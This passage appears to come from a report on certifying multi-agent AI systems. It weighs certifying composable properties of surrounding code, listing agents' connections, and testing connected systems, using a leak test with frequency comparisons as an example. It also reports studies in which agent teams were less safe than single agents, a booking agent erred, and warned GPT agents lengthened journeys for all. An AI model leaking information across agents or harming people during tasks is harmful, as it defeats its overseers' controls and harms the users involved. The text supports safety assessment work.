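The philosophy paper *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* argues that Markov-blanket boundaries can be nested and extend beyond an individual. On that view, a boundary around both agents is as legitimate as one around each agent, but an evaluator has to measure the joint boundary separately.

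### What to certify instead

One reply to the argument is to certify a composable property. Since nobody can yet prove such a property for a language model itself, the proof has to cover the code around it, as in LLMbda and multi-CaMeL. This approach makes the system somewhat less useful. Vendors also have to agree on labels in advance, or the booking agent's mistake can recur.

Another option is to certify the connections. Nannini and colleagues consider it a provider's basic task to list all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. An integrator could use this list to look for loops, cuts and forbidden paths. The list goes out of date as soon as an agent finds a new tool while running, unless code outside the model blocks unlisted connections. That would also block tasks that need a new tool. Someone must also have authority over the combined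 system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes deployments in which one organisation sets every agent's permissions and oversees the whole system. A chain of agents from several companies may have no such organisation.

The third possibility is to test the connected system, which can reveal leaks that tests of the parts miss. With McCullough's systems A and B and the probabilities McLean assigned to them, the low user would see both reports of "nothing to cancel" in about ten of 40 runs without a high message, and in none of 40 runs with one. This is strong evidence of a leak. The tester can get it without knowing how either system works, because the test requires comparing frequencies, not working out which runs are possible. The tester does have to know which secret to vary and which outputs to compare.

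Testing groups also helps designers find remedies. Srinivasan and colleagues restored most teams to roughly the safety of a single agent by appointing one coder as safety lead and having the manager write a safety specification. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% with stricter booking instructions. Other remedies that seemed just as natural, such as having agents review each other's work, did not reliably help the programming teams.

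The main difficulty is the number of combinations. Twenty agents form 1,140 groups of three, and the result can depend on who else is present. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. Adding one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and raised the average journey from 64 to 95 minutes. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. A certificate based on such tests would have to specify the population tested and be renewed when that population changed.
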